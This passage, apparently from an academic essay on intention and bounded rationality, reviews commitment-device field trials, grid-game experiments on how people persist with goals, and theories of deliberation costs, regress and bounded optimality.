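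Unlike McClennen and Gauthier, Bratman thinks a rational agent would not drink. His no-regret condition supports this, since someone who skips the toxin will have nothing to regret, and so he can recommend firmness to Ann without recommending the toxin. Many philosophers share his reaction. There is wide agreement that people should resist some temptations, but no such agreement that anyone should drink.

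### Goals that are painful to miss

An intention can have effects of its own even when nobody pays the person to form it. The economists Alexander Koch and Julia Nafziger, and separately Alice Hsiaw, have modelled present-biased people who set their own goals. In these models, the goal becomes a reference point. The person experiences any result below it as a loss, which affects her more than a gain of the same size. Setting a goal tonight therefore changes how she will feel about tomorrow's options.

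Suppose the agent sets itself the goal of starting the task, and missing the goal would bring an immediate disappointment of 1.2. Tomorrow, starting will be worth −1 and not starting −1.2, so it will start. The goal has the same effect as a penalty, but the agent needs no bank or friend to enforce it.

A goal helps only if the agent believes in it, because otherwise failure doesn't hurt. If the disappointment would be only 0.8, the agent can foresee that it won't start, so it can't seriously expect itself to. An ambitious goal can also be painful when bad luck spoils the result, so the agent may do better with a modest one. In Hsiaw's model, a person decides how long to hold out for a better payoff. Present bias tempts them to settle too early, and a goal encourages them to wait. The goal resembles an aspiration level that they set to control themselves.

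In these models, taking up a goal is a definite event that changes what a person does by giving her something new to lose. As with shame at abandoning the letter, someone who has set the goal has different utilities from someone who hasn't, so the difference in their conduct doesn't pass the test for goal adoption. Expected-utility theory can treat setting a goal as one more act, with disappointment as a possible consequence.

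### Trials with savers and gym members

If people know about their present bias, we would expect some to accept restrictions whose only benefit is to limit their later choices. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested this in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* with 1,777 existing or former clients of a Philippine bank. They offered 710 of them an account that paid the same interest as an ordinary one but blocked withdrawals until a date or a total that the client had chosen, and 202 (28%) opened one. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely to open one than other women, while the effect for men was small and not statistically significant.

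After a year, average savings had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer, including those who turned the account down, than in a control group. This difference was 81% of clients' average savings before the trial, but the estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10% level. The average increase was also not significantly different from that in a third group, which marketers had also visited to encourage saving in ordinary accounts. The evidence is clearer on a measure that limits the influence of a few large savers. The group assigned to the offer was 6 percentage points more likely than the marketing group to increase its savings by over a fifth.

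Half of the clients made no deposit after the first. Of the 62 who had chosen a target amount, only 6 reached it within the year, and the other 56 had locked up their own money. But all six put the money straight into a new restricted account, as did nearly everyone whose chosen date had passed.

*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) explains how a commitment device can hurt the people who choose it. Those most at risk know they have a self-control problem but underestimate it. Suppose the agent with the half weight believes that tomorrow it will give later things a weight of 0.55. It then expects starting to be worth 5.5 − 6 = −0.5, so it agrees to a penalty of 0.6 for not starting. When tomorrow comes, starting is worth −1, so the agent pays the penalty and leaves the task undone. An agent that expected to use a weight above 0.6 would avoid the penalty because it would see no need for the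 device.

An agent that understands its bias may also have good reason to refuse a commitment device. If the agent gave later costs and benefits only a tenth of their full weight, it would need a penalty of about 5 to make it start. Suppose there is an even chance that illness will prevent it from starting, and that the penalty would still apply. Today, the agent weighs both later days equally, so it expects the device to yield 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 5 = −0.5. With a weight of one half, a penalty of about 1 would be enough, and the same calculation would give +1.5. A device can therefore be least attractive to the agents with the strongest bias.

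John tested this at another Philippine bank with 913 people, most of them on low incomes. Half were assigned to be offered an account with fixed instalments and a penalty for falling three behind. Clients chose their own penalty, above a minimum, and the money went to charity. Of those who got the offer, 27% accepted. The offer raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, compared with 148 for an account like the one in the earlier trial. But 55% of those who accepted defaulted, and most lost about a day's wages.

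Of the 63 clients who defaulted, 35 stopped right after their opening deposit. Bad luck probably doesn't explain the defaults, because emergencies would have caused them throughout the savings period. Four-fifths of clients had chosen the lowest penalty allowed, which fits John's explanation that they underestimated what it would take to make them save. Present-biased people who reported little temptation were also more likely to open the account and then default, though the number of clients was small.

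Others may accept a commitment without wanting to control themselves. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019), Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they made enough visits in the next four weeks. With a target of 12 visits, 49% chose the conditional payment. They also offered members $80 on condition that they made *fewer* visits than the target. Depending on the target, 27% to 34% accepted, and nearly half of those who committed to going more also committed to going less, though nobody could use both contracts for self-control. Members don't seem to have misread the offers, since those who expected to visit more thought they were more likely to meet the first condition and less likely to meet the second.

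Carrera and colleagues think many members misjudged what the contracts were worth, or perhaps felt pressure to say yes. They estimate that members gave later benefits a weight of 0.55 on average but expected to give them 0.84. In the task example, someone with these weights would expect starting to be worth 8.4 − 6 = +2.4, then find it worth 5.5 − 6 = −0.5. When members learned that people at their gym tended to overestimate their visits, fewer of them committed to going more.

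Members who wanted the 12-visit contract and got it made about 3.5 extra visits, but Carrera and colleagues estimate that those who chose it lost an average of $18.69 each, after allowing for the long-run benefits of exercise. That estimate depends on their model of present bias, but the members who chose both contracts are evidence that accepting a device isn't always a sign of self-knowledge. Results also vary by setting. In John's table of earlier trials, 34% of smokers who staked their savings on quitting passed the test, while data-entry workers who chose their own targets met them 97% of the time.

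### Does a device create a goal or enforce one?

A penalty above 1 gets the agent to start the task whether or not it adopted the task as a goal. Two agents with the same preferences and penalty will both start, even if one had resolved to do the task and the other has forgotten why it agreed to the penalty. Accepting the penalty doesn't require adopting a goal either. Today the task is worth +2, and a sophisticated agent can see that it will get this value only with a commitment device, so its beliefs and utilities are enough to explain why it accepts the penalty.

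John's trial comes close to separating the effect of a goal from that of a commitment device, because marketers encouraged people in every group to write a savings plan with a purpose, an amount and a date. Those in the control group who wrote a plan saved an average of 27 pesos at the bank, while those who were also offered binding instalments saved 456. For saving at the bank, enforcement mattered far more than having a plan. Many people in the control group evidently still kept their goals, since 41% of those who answered a later survey had bought or paid for what they had planned.

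One result hints that signing up for a device can do more than enforce a goal. The account that only blocked withdrawals raised savings modestly, but people offered it were 13 percentage points more likely than the control group to have made their planned purchase, and 12 points more likely to have borrowed money for it. The account did not require them to buy or borrow anything. John suggests that signing the contract may have committed them psychologically to the purchase. If so, signing led some of them to adopt a goal that the account could not enforce.

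## Do people act as if they had taken up a goal, compared with an optimal planner?

Nobody knows exactly how much a bank client values a finished house or a day's wages, so it is hard to say what an ideal agent would have done in her place. In a game, the experimenter sets the rewards and can calculate the best move from each position, then compare it with the moves people make.

### Two equally good restaurants

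Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, had people steer a hungry character across a 15 × 15 grid. The character started equally far from two restaurants, and the player had to reach either one in as few steps as possible. At each step, there was a 10% chance that the character moved to a neighbouring square other than the one the player chose. Players earned a small bonus for efficiency, and the instructions did not mention intention or commitment.

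Fifty students played ten rounds each. The drifts were random in the first nine. In the tenth, the computer waited until the player first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, then pushed the character one square the opposite way. The restaurant the player had been heading for was now two steps farther than the other. Someone who only wanted to save steps would have changed course, but 35 of the 50 players went on to their original restaurant. Cheng and colleagues also ran a reward-maximising program, based on a Markov decision process, through the same round 50 times, and it never went to the original restaurant. In a questionnaire afterwards, no player reported noticing anything different about the last round.

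Some of the random drifts had similar effects. When a drift left the original restaurant farther away, players still went there in 12 of 14 cases, and the program in none of 10. When a drift left the two restaurants equally far away, players stayed with the original in 30 of 41 cases, and the program in 26 of 52.

An ideal agent may pick one of two tied options and keep to it, so the equal-distance cases are compatible with ideal agency. The other cases are incompatible with it if players valued only saving steps.

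The last round also comes close to the test for goal adoption. Two players with the same grid and rewards could have their characters on the same square, two steps closer to the right-hand restaurant than to the left-hand one. One was heading for the left-hand restaurant before a push, and the other had been heading right all along. The first player will probably still go left. The second will almost certainly go right, since players in the first nine rounds reached the restaurant they first headed for 96% of the time. The difference comes from something inside the first player, though it could still be a difference in what the two players value.

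### Closing off the alternative

Cheng and colleagues then added walls to the grid, so that players came to a fork. One branch led to only one of the restaurants, while the other kept both within reach for longer. Both branches were equally short. These are the shares of players' choices that went to the branch with only one restaurant:

| Steps before the fork | In the laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
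| 0 | 43% | 34% |
| 1 | 44% | not tested |
| 2 | 65% | not tested |
| 4 | 86% | 64% |
| 6 | 80% | not tested |

The reward-maximising program had no preference at any distance. Twenty people played in the laboratory and 31 online. The laboratory figures for zero and one step do not differ significantly from a half, but the online figure of 34% does. So players who reached the fork immediately preferred to keep both restaurants as options, but players who had walked a few steps first preferred to rule one out.

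The shape of the walls might have attracted players to one branch. To check this, Cheng and colleagues gave another 30 people the same walls with the restaurants moved slightly, so that both branches kept both restaurants within reach. These players chose the two branches about equally often, whether they reached the fork immediately or after four steps.

The early preference is easy to justify, because a random drift might bring one restaurant closer and a player who can still go to either is more likely to benefit. The same reasoning favoured the northern street, with its footbridge that might be open. The advantage here must have been tiny, because it did not show up in the program's choices. The later preference gives up this small advantage. It makes more sense for a limited agent that has already settled on a restaurant, because the wall in effect commits it to that choice and it no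 longer has to compare the two.

In a third game, 20 people collected dots on a grid that always held two. Whenever a player reached one, it vanished and a new one appeared elsewhere, so the player could go next to the leftover dot or the new one. Unlike the program, players favoured the leftover dot. When both were equally far away, they chose the leftover dot roughly 57% of the time and set off towards it faster, after 353 milliseconds on average compared with 405 for the new dot. They still chose the leftover dot in 17% of cases when it was five steps farther away than the new one, but chose the new dot in only 4% of cases when it was five steps farther away.

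Cheng and colleagues conclude that players had already planned to go to the leftover dot next while they were heading to the first. This would be a partial plan in Bratman's sense. But the leftover dot had been on the screen for longer, and players set off within half a second of the new dot appearing, so they may sometimes not have noticed the new dot. Their beliefs would then differ from the program's, and the bias would be weaker evidence for commitment than the push in the first game.

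Committing to a later goal seems to develop around the age of six. In *The development of commitment*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested 50 five- and six-year-olds in Hangzhou, and only the six-year-olds committed to partial plans. Children who relied more on proactive control (keeping a goal in mind before it is needed) also committed more, with a correlation of 0.40. Younger children can already stick to a goal they have chosen. In *Because I want to*, Chu and Schulz (2022) showed adults and children aged four to six cartoons of two good deeds, such as helping a hungry kitten or a lost one, and had them choose one. They tended to keep to their choice even when it later turned out to be harder than the alternative.

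### When somebody else is there

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, repeated the game with the final push and varied the company. Each version had 50 players:

| Situation | Kept to the original restaurant |
|---|---|
| Alone in a private room | 56% |
| Beside a program that players took for a person | 88% |
| Beside another player | 92% |
| Alone in the game, with someone reading a book in the room | 86% |

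The players who were alone persisted somewhat less often than players in the original experiment, who did so 70% of the time, but far more often than they made mistakes. In the first nine rounds, they ended up at the farther restaurant only 1.8% of the time.

The person with the book sat diagonally behind the player and did not watch the game. Players in this version wasted no more steps in the first nine rounds than those who played alone, so the person's presence doesn't seem to have distracted them. It affected them mainly when the push made their original restaurant the worse choice.

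Adding a second character to the grid also changed how people played. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues told players that it didn't matter whether both characters went to the same restaurant, but players still went to a different one from the program in 70% of rounds, and pairs of people ended up at different restaurants in 66%. They also took longer to reveal where they were going, as if waiting to see what the other would do. Players evidently cared about more than saving steps, which complicates any comparison with a program that only minimizes steps.

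### Filling a fishing net

On the grid, people can change course in a moment without losing anything. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, studied a harder case, in which giving up a goal means losing all progress towards it. Players earned 25 pence for each net they filled with seafood. On every turn, the game offered some quantity of crab, octopus and fish. A net could hold only one kind, so players had to empty it before switching to another. The quantities drifted from turn to turn and occasionally jumped or collapsed.

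Suppose a player's net holds 30 creatures and already contains 20 crabs. If the game now offers only 2 crabs a turn, she needs five more turns to fill the net. If it also offers 10 octopuses a turn, she can empty the net and fill it with octopuses in three. If the offers stay the same, she should therefore throw the crabs away and switch. But offers change during the game, so Holton and colleagues compared players with a model that simulates many possible futures and chooses the creature that fills the net soonest on average. The model's choices are close to optimal.

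The model predicted the choices of the 30 players better than three simpler rules did, so players were evidently looking ahead. But they stayed with their current creature longer than was optimal under the model, and this bias grew as the net filled up. The model already accounts for how few turns a nearly full net needs, so the growing reluctance to switch went beyond any sensible reason to finish.

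Holton and colleagues also measured attention. In a second session, pictures of the three creatures flashed up in random places before each choice, and players had to click where each had been. They knew their answers would not affect the offers. Players were faster and more accurate for the creature they were collecting. Their accuracy for that creature rose the longer they had been collecting it, while their accuracy for the other two did not change. Players whose attention favoured the current creature more strongly also persisted more, with a correlation of 0.50, although the two measures came from different sessions. With only 30 players, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.73.

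Players' choices changed in a similar way as the net filled. They responded less both to the quality of the other offers and to a collapse in the current one, but their response to the other offers faded faster. In terms of the 1988 planning architecture, this resembles a compatibility filter that tightens as the agent nears finishing but still lets very good offers through.

In brain scans, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, tracked progress with the net even between choices, and did so more strongly in players who persisted more. Holton and colleagues then gave the game to 23 people with brain damage. The four with damage to this area persisted less than the other patients and less than healthy people of the same age. A group of five, identified by a separate analysis, needed about 0.8 fewer turns per net than the other patients.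 They also needed slightly fewer turns than the healthy group, but that difference could easily be chance. Their choices were no more random than other people's, so they seem to have given up goals at sensible moments. Four or five patients are very few, but the results suggest that the area contributes to persistence and does not only track progress.

### Persisting when progress is safe

People might stick with a nearly finished goal only because they hate to waste their progress. *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025) therefore uses a game in which players keep their progress when they switch. Players collect tokens showing a cat, a hat or a car, and earn 10 points for every seven that match. On each turn they try for one kind of token. In some blocks of 30 turns, one kind turns up 80% of the time when a player tries for it, and each of the other two only 20%. In the next block,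 a different kind becomes the easy one. A player with five cats can leave them, collect hats for a while and come back to the cats later.

Players favoured the set with the most tokens over the set that was easiest to extend, even when the difference was 80% to 20%. This was sometimes sensible, because a set that needs one more token may be worth finishing first. So Aenugu and O'Doherty built a forward-looking program that estimates how soon it could finish each set. On turns when this program would have chosen a less advanced set, players still tended to choose the most advanced one. They often returned to it after leaving it and completed far fewer sets than the program. In one experiment, they did only slightly better than a program that always chose the most advanced set, and in another they did no better.

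Players may have favoured the advanced set partly because they didn't realise how much easier the other set had become. In another version, Aenugu and O'Doherty announced the odds at the start of each block without revealing which token was the easy one. Players did better and favoured the advanced set less, but the bias remained.

Their explanation is that people value a goal by its momentum:

momentum = progress so far × current rate of progress

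Suppose a player has five of seven cats, which now turn up 20% of the time, and one of seven hats, which turn up 80% of the time. The player needs two more cats, which will take 2 / 0.2 = 10 turns on average, or six more hats, which will take 6 / 0.8 = 7.5 turns, so the hats are faster on average. But the momentum of the cats is 5/7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the hats' is 1/7 × 0.8 = 0.11, so a player guided by momentum will keep trying for cats. In the full model, players also learn the rate of progress gradually, so the cats keep some of the momentum they had when they were easy to get.

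This model fitted players' choices better than the alternatives, including versions of the forward-looking program that learned the odds imperfectly. A further experiment separated the two ideas by making the cat set four tokens long, the hat set six and the car set eight. A player with two of four cats and six of eight cars needs two more tokens to finish either set, but has half of the cat set and three-quarters of the car set. When Aenugu and O'Doherty fitted the forward-looking model to people's choices, it predicted a general preference for the short cat set. People had no such preference, and the momentum model matched their choices more closely.

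Valuing goals by momentum did almost as well as looking ahead in simulations where the odds drifted gradually, and it took less computation. It did worse when the odds reversed suddenly, as they did for the players.

An agent that relied on momentum alone would not need to adopt a goal. Two players with the same tokens and the same estimates of each rate would calculate the same momentum for every set, so they would favour the same set whichever one each had been pursuing. But the fitted model also keeps track of a current goal, with a penalty for leaving it and a tendency to stay that grows each time the player chooses it. These parts could make the two players act differently. Aenugu and O'Doherty included them in all the main models they compared, so the comparison shows that momentum adds something beyond these parts, but not how much the parts themselves add.

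Every third turn, players also reported which set they were pursuing. Their next choice matched the report only 73% to 80% of the time, depending on the experiment. Some of the mismatches may be careless answers, but in others the player seems to have tried something else for a turn without giving up the goal.

### Other reasons to persist

A program that counts only steps is a useful benchmark for efficiency, but comparing people with it does not show why they do better or worse. People could depart from the best route for several reasons, only some of which involve taking up a goal.

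Sunk-cost bias, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it, could explain much of the persistence with the fishing net, where switching destroys what the player has collected. Holton and colleagues think selective attention is the better explanation. Their evidence fits that view, but a player who hated waste might also watch the current creature more closely, and the brain damage could have reduced either selective attention or the dislike of waste. Sunk costs are a poor explanation of the restaurant game, because the player had put almost no effort into reaching one restaurant in particular. Before the push, every step had brought the character closer to both restaurants by the same amount, except for a single step towards one of them, which the push cancelled. In the token game, players lost nothing by switching, though they may still have disliked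 leaving a set unfinished.

The effort of changing plans is a more plausible explanation for persistence in the restaurant game. Suppose two extra steps lower a player's utility by 0.2 and working out a new route lowers it by 0.3. The player should then keep going, by the same rule that applied to reconsidering the detour. Cheng and colleagues doubt that effort is the whole explanation, because a grid without walls needs hardly any planning. Chu and Schulz's cartoons needed even less. Effort also can't easily explain why persistence rose from 56% to 86% when someone was reading a book in the corner, since that person doesn't make a new route harder to find.

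Even if effort explained the persistence, it would not replace goal adoption as an explanation. If players keep to the original restaurant to avoid thinking again, they must have stored that choice, much as the agent that turned down coffee had stored its decision to post the letter. To show whether this happens, the experiments would need to vary how hard it is to replan, and Cheng and colleagues suggest doing so.

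Habit could have played some part on the grid, since a player who has just pressed the left arrow may press it again after being pushed to the right. That would not explain why players preferred one branch of a fork at the start and the other after four steps. In the other two games, the creatures or cards changed places on the screen from turn to turn, so players could not persist just by repeating a movement. They could still have had a habit of choosing the same goal, but a habit that starts when the player first chooses the goal and continues whatever movement it takes is already close to what goal adoption means.

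The effect of company suggests that people persist partly to look consistent, which could matter even when they are alone. *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self*, by Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, proposes that people carry an imagined audience with them, a "social inner eye". In the earlier experiment, a program that guessed each player's destination from the moves so far indeed identified it sooner from people's routes than from the reward-maximising program's.

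If players dislike seeming fickle, changing course lowers their utility, just as shame at abandoning the letter would. Persistence in front of others is therefore poor evidence of goal adoption as defined here. The same is true of persistence in private to the extent that players imagine an audience, which nobody has measured. A wish to seem consistent is a less natural explanation for the preference for leftover dots, because nobody would have seen a player who took the new dot abandon anything.

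Chu and Schulz offer another explanation: having a goal is rewarding in itself. Someone who adopts one immediately gains information about what to do and how to act. Adoption would then be a real event, but one that changes utilities, like setting a goal that is painful to miss. This also doesn't fully explain why players in the restaurant game keep their old goal. A player who changed course would immediately have another, equally clear goal, so she would need some further reason to prefer the old one.

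### From weighing to doing

In an older psychological theory, Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer argued that people's thinking changes distinctly once they choose a goal. Before the choice they weigh what to pursue, and afterward they concentrate on how to achieve it. *Optimizing free will*, an essay from ISSEP, a society for existential psychology, lists the four stages of Gollwitzer's 1990 version as deliberation, planning, action and evaluation. During deliberation, people choose something that they both want and believe they can attain. This is close to expected-utility theory, so on this account the distinctive part of taking up a goal comes after the utility calculation. The essay criticizes this picture of deliberation as too tidy and notes that most research has concerned the three later stages.

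The best-known practical idea to come from this work is the if-then plan, or implementation intention. Someone who wants to write more might decide, "If I finish dinner before eight, I will go straight to my desk." She has filled a gap in a partial plan ahead of time, so she doesn't need to deliberate after dinner. Cheng and colleagues describe a 1997 study in which Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter asked people in early December to list projects for the Christmas holiday. Four weeks after the holiday, those who had been asked to plan in more detail had completed more of their projects.

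This is evidence that planning helps people follow through, but it is less clear what it implies about taking up a goal, because everyone in the study had already chosen projects. Planning in detail may also have changed what they believed, for instance by making them notice that a project would fit into a free afternoon. The push on the grid is a cleaner test because the player can see both restaurants and how far away they are.

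### Does commitment grow gradually?

Holton and colleagues object to a sharp division between weighing options and pursuing a goal. If people stopped weighing options once they had chosen a goal, it would be hard to explain how they ever abandon it when they should. Attention can vary in strength, so a person can concentrate on one goal and still notice an exceptional alternative. In the fishing game, attention to the current creature and reluctance to abandon it both grew over time, with no obvious point at which commitment began.

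The forks on the grid also seem to show gradual growth, since the preference for the closed branch was 44% after one step, 65% after two and 86% after four. But averages like these can conceal sudden changes. Suppose that a player who has settled on a restaurant takes the closed branch 86% of the time, and a player who hasn't takes it 43% of the time. If s is the share of rounds in which players have settled by the second step, then:

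0.86s + 0.43(1 − s) = 0.65

This gives s ≈ 0.51. Players could therefore have produced the same 65% by settling abruptly in every round, at a different moment each time, if about half of them had settled by the second step. The averages can't distinguish this from a commitment that strengthens a little with every step.

The reversed preference online is better evidence for a change of state. Players who met the fork at once chose the closed branch only 34% of the time, whereas they should have had no preference if commitment simply grew from nothing. They seem to have been keeping their options open before settling. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues likewise describe people as first avoiding commitment and then committing firmly. On the open grid, players who took longer to reveal a destination were also more likely to reach it. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberating longer makes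 people commit more firmly, but a player who reveals a destination late also has fewer steps left in which a drift could change the best choice.

Attention to the current creature starts to increase only after the player has put some of it in the net. This later growth does not rule out a change at the time of the choice. Someone might decide quickly and then become harder to distract over the following minutes, as Altmann and Trafton's model of memory would suggest.

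The definition of goal adoption does not require the internal change to be instantaneous, so a gradual change counts more against a strict division into phases than against adoption. But there may be no exact moment when a person took up a goal. The woman who bought a Portuguese book on Tuesday may have been half committed on Monday, when a very good alternative could still have drawn her away but an ordinary one could not.

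## Is a limited agent only an ideal agent that pays for thinking?

In most of the examples so far, a limited agent did well to keep a goal because reconsidering it took effort. But expected-utility theory can account for that effort if we include it in the agent's utility and count each piece of thinking as one of the agent's possible actions. The limited agent then looks like an ideal agent with a larger problem to solve. If ideal agents never take up goals, this one shouldn't either.

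*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) begins with a remark Savage made in 1967. To comply with expected-utility theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

### Thinking as an action

The statistician I. J. Good defined type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", which Russell and Subramanian quote in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Type I rationality is ordinary maximising, which ignores those costs.

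Russell and Wefald's model, which lay behind the adaptive Tileworld agent, turns the idea into a procedure. Schut and Wooldridge's *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* describes it in full. Before taking its default action, the agent compares all the computations it could do. It does the one with the highest value net of the time required, then repeats the comparison, and acts once no computation has a positive net value. For example, a chief executive about to close some factories might first spend a week on a simulation, but only if the chance of finding a better policy is worth a week's delay.

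For the friend's invitation to coffee, this gives the same answer as the rule for reconsidering. If only one invitation in ten is any good, the agent should post the letter without weighing the invitation. The committed agent did this because its plans ruled out coffee. But an uncommitted agent with the same estimates can work out that weighing the invitation isn't worthwhile, so it will post the letter too. Its earlier decision to weigh the invitation now looks like a failure to maximise, not a result of lacking a goal.

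Whether the default action could be the adopted goal depends on the version of Russell and Wefald's model. In the simplest version, the default is given, so two agents with the same beliefs and utilities could have different defaults. In the more detailed version, the default is whichever action has the highest estimated utility. Agents with different defaults then have different beliefs (unless their options tie), so the case fails the test for goal adoption.

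The objection therefore succeeds for an agent that can estimate the value of thinking without effort. Real agents can't, because estimating it takes effort too. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) describes the optimal selection of computations as computationally intractable and proposes a method for learning to approximate it.

Russell and Wefald also made simplifying assumptions, one of which is that the agent values each computation as if it had to act straight afterwards. Suppose the agent could find out who else is coming for coffee and which café they have chosen. Each inquiry lowers the agent's utility by 0.1. Neither answer alone would change its mind, but acting on both would raise its utility by 0.5 on average. The agent values the first inquiry at −0.1, so it never starts, and it misses a net gain of 0.3.

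### Deciding how to decide

If working out whether to think also takes effort, the agent seems to need to solve a still larger problem that includes this effort. But solving that problem takes effort too, and so on without end. Savage suspected in the 1950s that treating thought as an act would lead to such a regress.

An endless sequence is harmless if, from some level on, every further level recommends the same thing. *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (Mongin 2000) shows that this may not happen, using a simple version of a model from *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision* (Mongin and Walliser 1988). In the model, a firm wants to adjust its output to the wage rate, and pays programmers at that same rate to calculate the best output. The firm's original problem left out the programmers' pay, and including it can change the best output.

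In the letter example, suppose the best rule is to make the detour if the road is clear and otherwise go straight on. On a clear day, the rule "always make the detour" leads to the same action with less effort, because the agent needn't check the road. On a blocked day, "never make the detour" does the same. So once the effort of applying a rule counts, one of the simple rules is always better than the original. But the agent has to know what kind of day it is to pick the right simple rule, and only the next level counts the effort of finding out. At that level, a simpler way of picking is better for the same reason, but it stops being the best at the level after that.

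Mongin proves that the regress never settles if rules that distinguish more cases always take more effort, unless the best rule is to do the same thing in every case. He concludes that maximising can be positively irrational, because the principle of maximising doesn't justify the way the agent applies it. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the wage rate affects the cost of thinking at every level, and Mongin grants that the regress would change completely without it.

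Mongin argues that a theorist who relies on the claim that nobody thinks about thinking beyond the second or third level has shown only that people maximise up to some level and then do something else. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin accepts that people stop and considers the real problem to be explaining why it is rational to stop where they do.

Lipman is more hopeful. In one of his examples, a person can take $100 or gamble on a 500-digit number, winning $200 if it isn't prime and nothing if it is. She knows the rule but can't see what it implies, so Lipman treats her as uncertain, even though only one answer is logically possible. She could guess, use a computer or buy a book of algorithms. She may also be uncertain about each of these options and have ways to learn more about them. Lipman proves that if a theorist keeps adding such options, going beyond every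 finite level, the list eventually includes every way she could improve her view of the options on it. She takes whichever option she perceives as best, and doesn't have to think through the endless sequence herself.

This partly supports the objection, because it lets a theorist consistently describe a limited agent as choosing its best option. But Lipman's proof doesn't show how to construct the list, and it takes the agent's perceptions as given, however inaccurate they are. On this description, limited agents differ from ideal ones only in those perceptions. If one agent dismisses an invitation that another would weigh, Lipman's model can represent this as a difference in how they perceive the option of weighing it. The model doesn't explain that difference, which may come from a stored goal.

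Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, avoids the regress by separating the problem of what to do from the problem of how to decide, and perhaps from a third problem of how to choose a way of deciding. Each has its own best answer, and a person doesn't need a single solution that covers them all. On this view, an agent that turns down coffee worth 1.5 out of a sensible habit has decided rationally but has not done the rational thing. By contrast, Simon, in *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality*, calls behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. By that standard, the refusal itself would also be rational. Neither verdict makes the agent ideal, because an ideal agent would have gone for coffee.

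### Choosing the best program

Russell and Subramanian attribute the problem with type II rationality to its focus on single decisions. Their alternative, bounded optimality, applies to whole programs. We fix a machine, the situations it may face, how likely each is, and a utility function that scores what happens. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on that machine has a higher expected score. The definition needs no separate penalty for thinking, because a program that thinks too long acts too late and scores badly.

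If a machine can run only finitely many programs, at least one of them must do best. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any of about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Some of them play legal chess, and at least one of those would do best under tournament conditions, though nobody knows which. A program that always found the perfect move would be of little use, since it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

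Russell and Subramanian work out the best programs for simpler machines, such as one that reads addresses and sorts the post. Suppose it has three ways of reading an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next item always arrives after 8 seconds, the machine should use the slowest method. If the item is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the slowest method has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The middle method is better, with an expected value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

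The designer can do this calculation once and build a machine that uses the middle method every time. The machine never calculates how long to think, so it faces no regress. The designer's effort may be considerable, but it doesn't slow the machine down. People have no designer, but evolution, upbringing and experience may have similarly given them some good habits of thought.

The best program for an agent with longer errands may well store a goal. Suppose the agent on the parcel round has found that posting the letter would gain it 0.9, and that eight invitations or other errands will come up on the way. Each has a one in ten chance of being worth 1.5. Here are three possible programs:

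- One weighs every offer in full. This costs up to 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, and the rare good offers don't make up for it.
- Another first estimates whether each offer is worth weighing. If an estimate costs 0.05, the agent loses 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 and always concludes that it should carry on, so it ends up with 0.5.
- The last records that it is going to post the letter and rejects whatever clashes with that. If checking for a clash costs 0.01, it ends up with 0.9 − 0.08 = 0.82.

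A program that ignored every offer would do slightly better on this walk, but it would turn down coffee on mornings when it had nothing else to do.

To apply the test for goal adoption to the program that keeps a record, suppose we erase the record without changing the agent's beliefs or utilities. Nothing then conflicts with the next invitation, so the agent weighs it and may go for coffee. With the record in place, the agent goes on to the post box. The record can therefore change what the agent does, even though the agent is running the best of the three programs.

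The proof that ideal agents have no use for such a record assumed that an internal marker doesn't affect the agent's utility. That assumption is false here because, although both agents dislike effort equally, the one whose marker is on has less thinking left to do. A critic can fairly reply that the marker is now just part of the agent's situation, like its position on the street, and that the agent is following the best policy for a larger problem that includes its memory. But this doesn't remove goal adoption, because switching the marker on is still a change in the agent's internal state that affects what it does next and isn't a change of belief or utility.

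The example depends on the numbers I chose, and other programs might do better still. If estimating the value of thinking reduced utility by only 0.005, the program that makes the estimate would beat the one that keeps a record. Russell and Subramanian's proofs don't settle the question either, because their machines clear their memory after each action. This works for a sorter, which finishes with each item before the next arrives, but it means the machines can't keep a goal from one action to the next.

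### Is satisficing just maximising with search costs?

An aspiration level can also be part of an optimal design. Russell and Subramanian describe a program that tries methods under a time limit that doubles with each attempt, and stops as soon as an answer is good enough. With the three reading methods and limits of 2, 4 and 8 seconds, it runs the fastest method twice and then the slowest, for a total of 11 seconds. On a machine four times as fast, the same runs take less than 3 seconds.

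Suppose each second of delay reduces an answer's value by 0.05. The slowest method is then the best for the original machine, with a net value of 0.7 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.35. If the designer sets the aspiration level at 0.7, the doubling program on the faster machine produces an equally good answer sooner. Russell and Subramanian prove that, with a suitable aspiration level, such a program does at least as well as the best program on the original machine if its own machine is faster by some constant factor. The designer maximises when choosing the aspiration level, even though the program itself satisfices.

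So satisficing need not compete with maximising, if satisficing describes how an agent searches and maximising is the standard for judging the result. But many satisficers would do badly by that standard. Thorstad gives the example of someone booking a hotel room for a conference who wants to pay less than $150, stay within five miles, have at least three stars and get breakfast. She rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then takes a barely acceptable one for nearly $150. Someone maximising while accounting for search costs would have weighed the extra mile against saving nearly $50.

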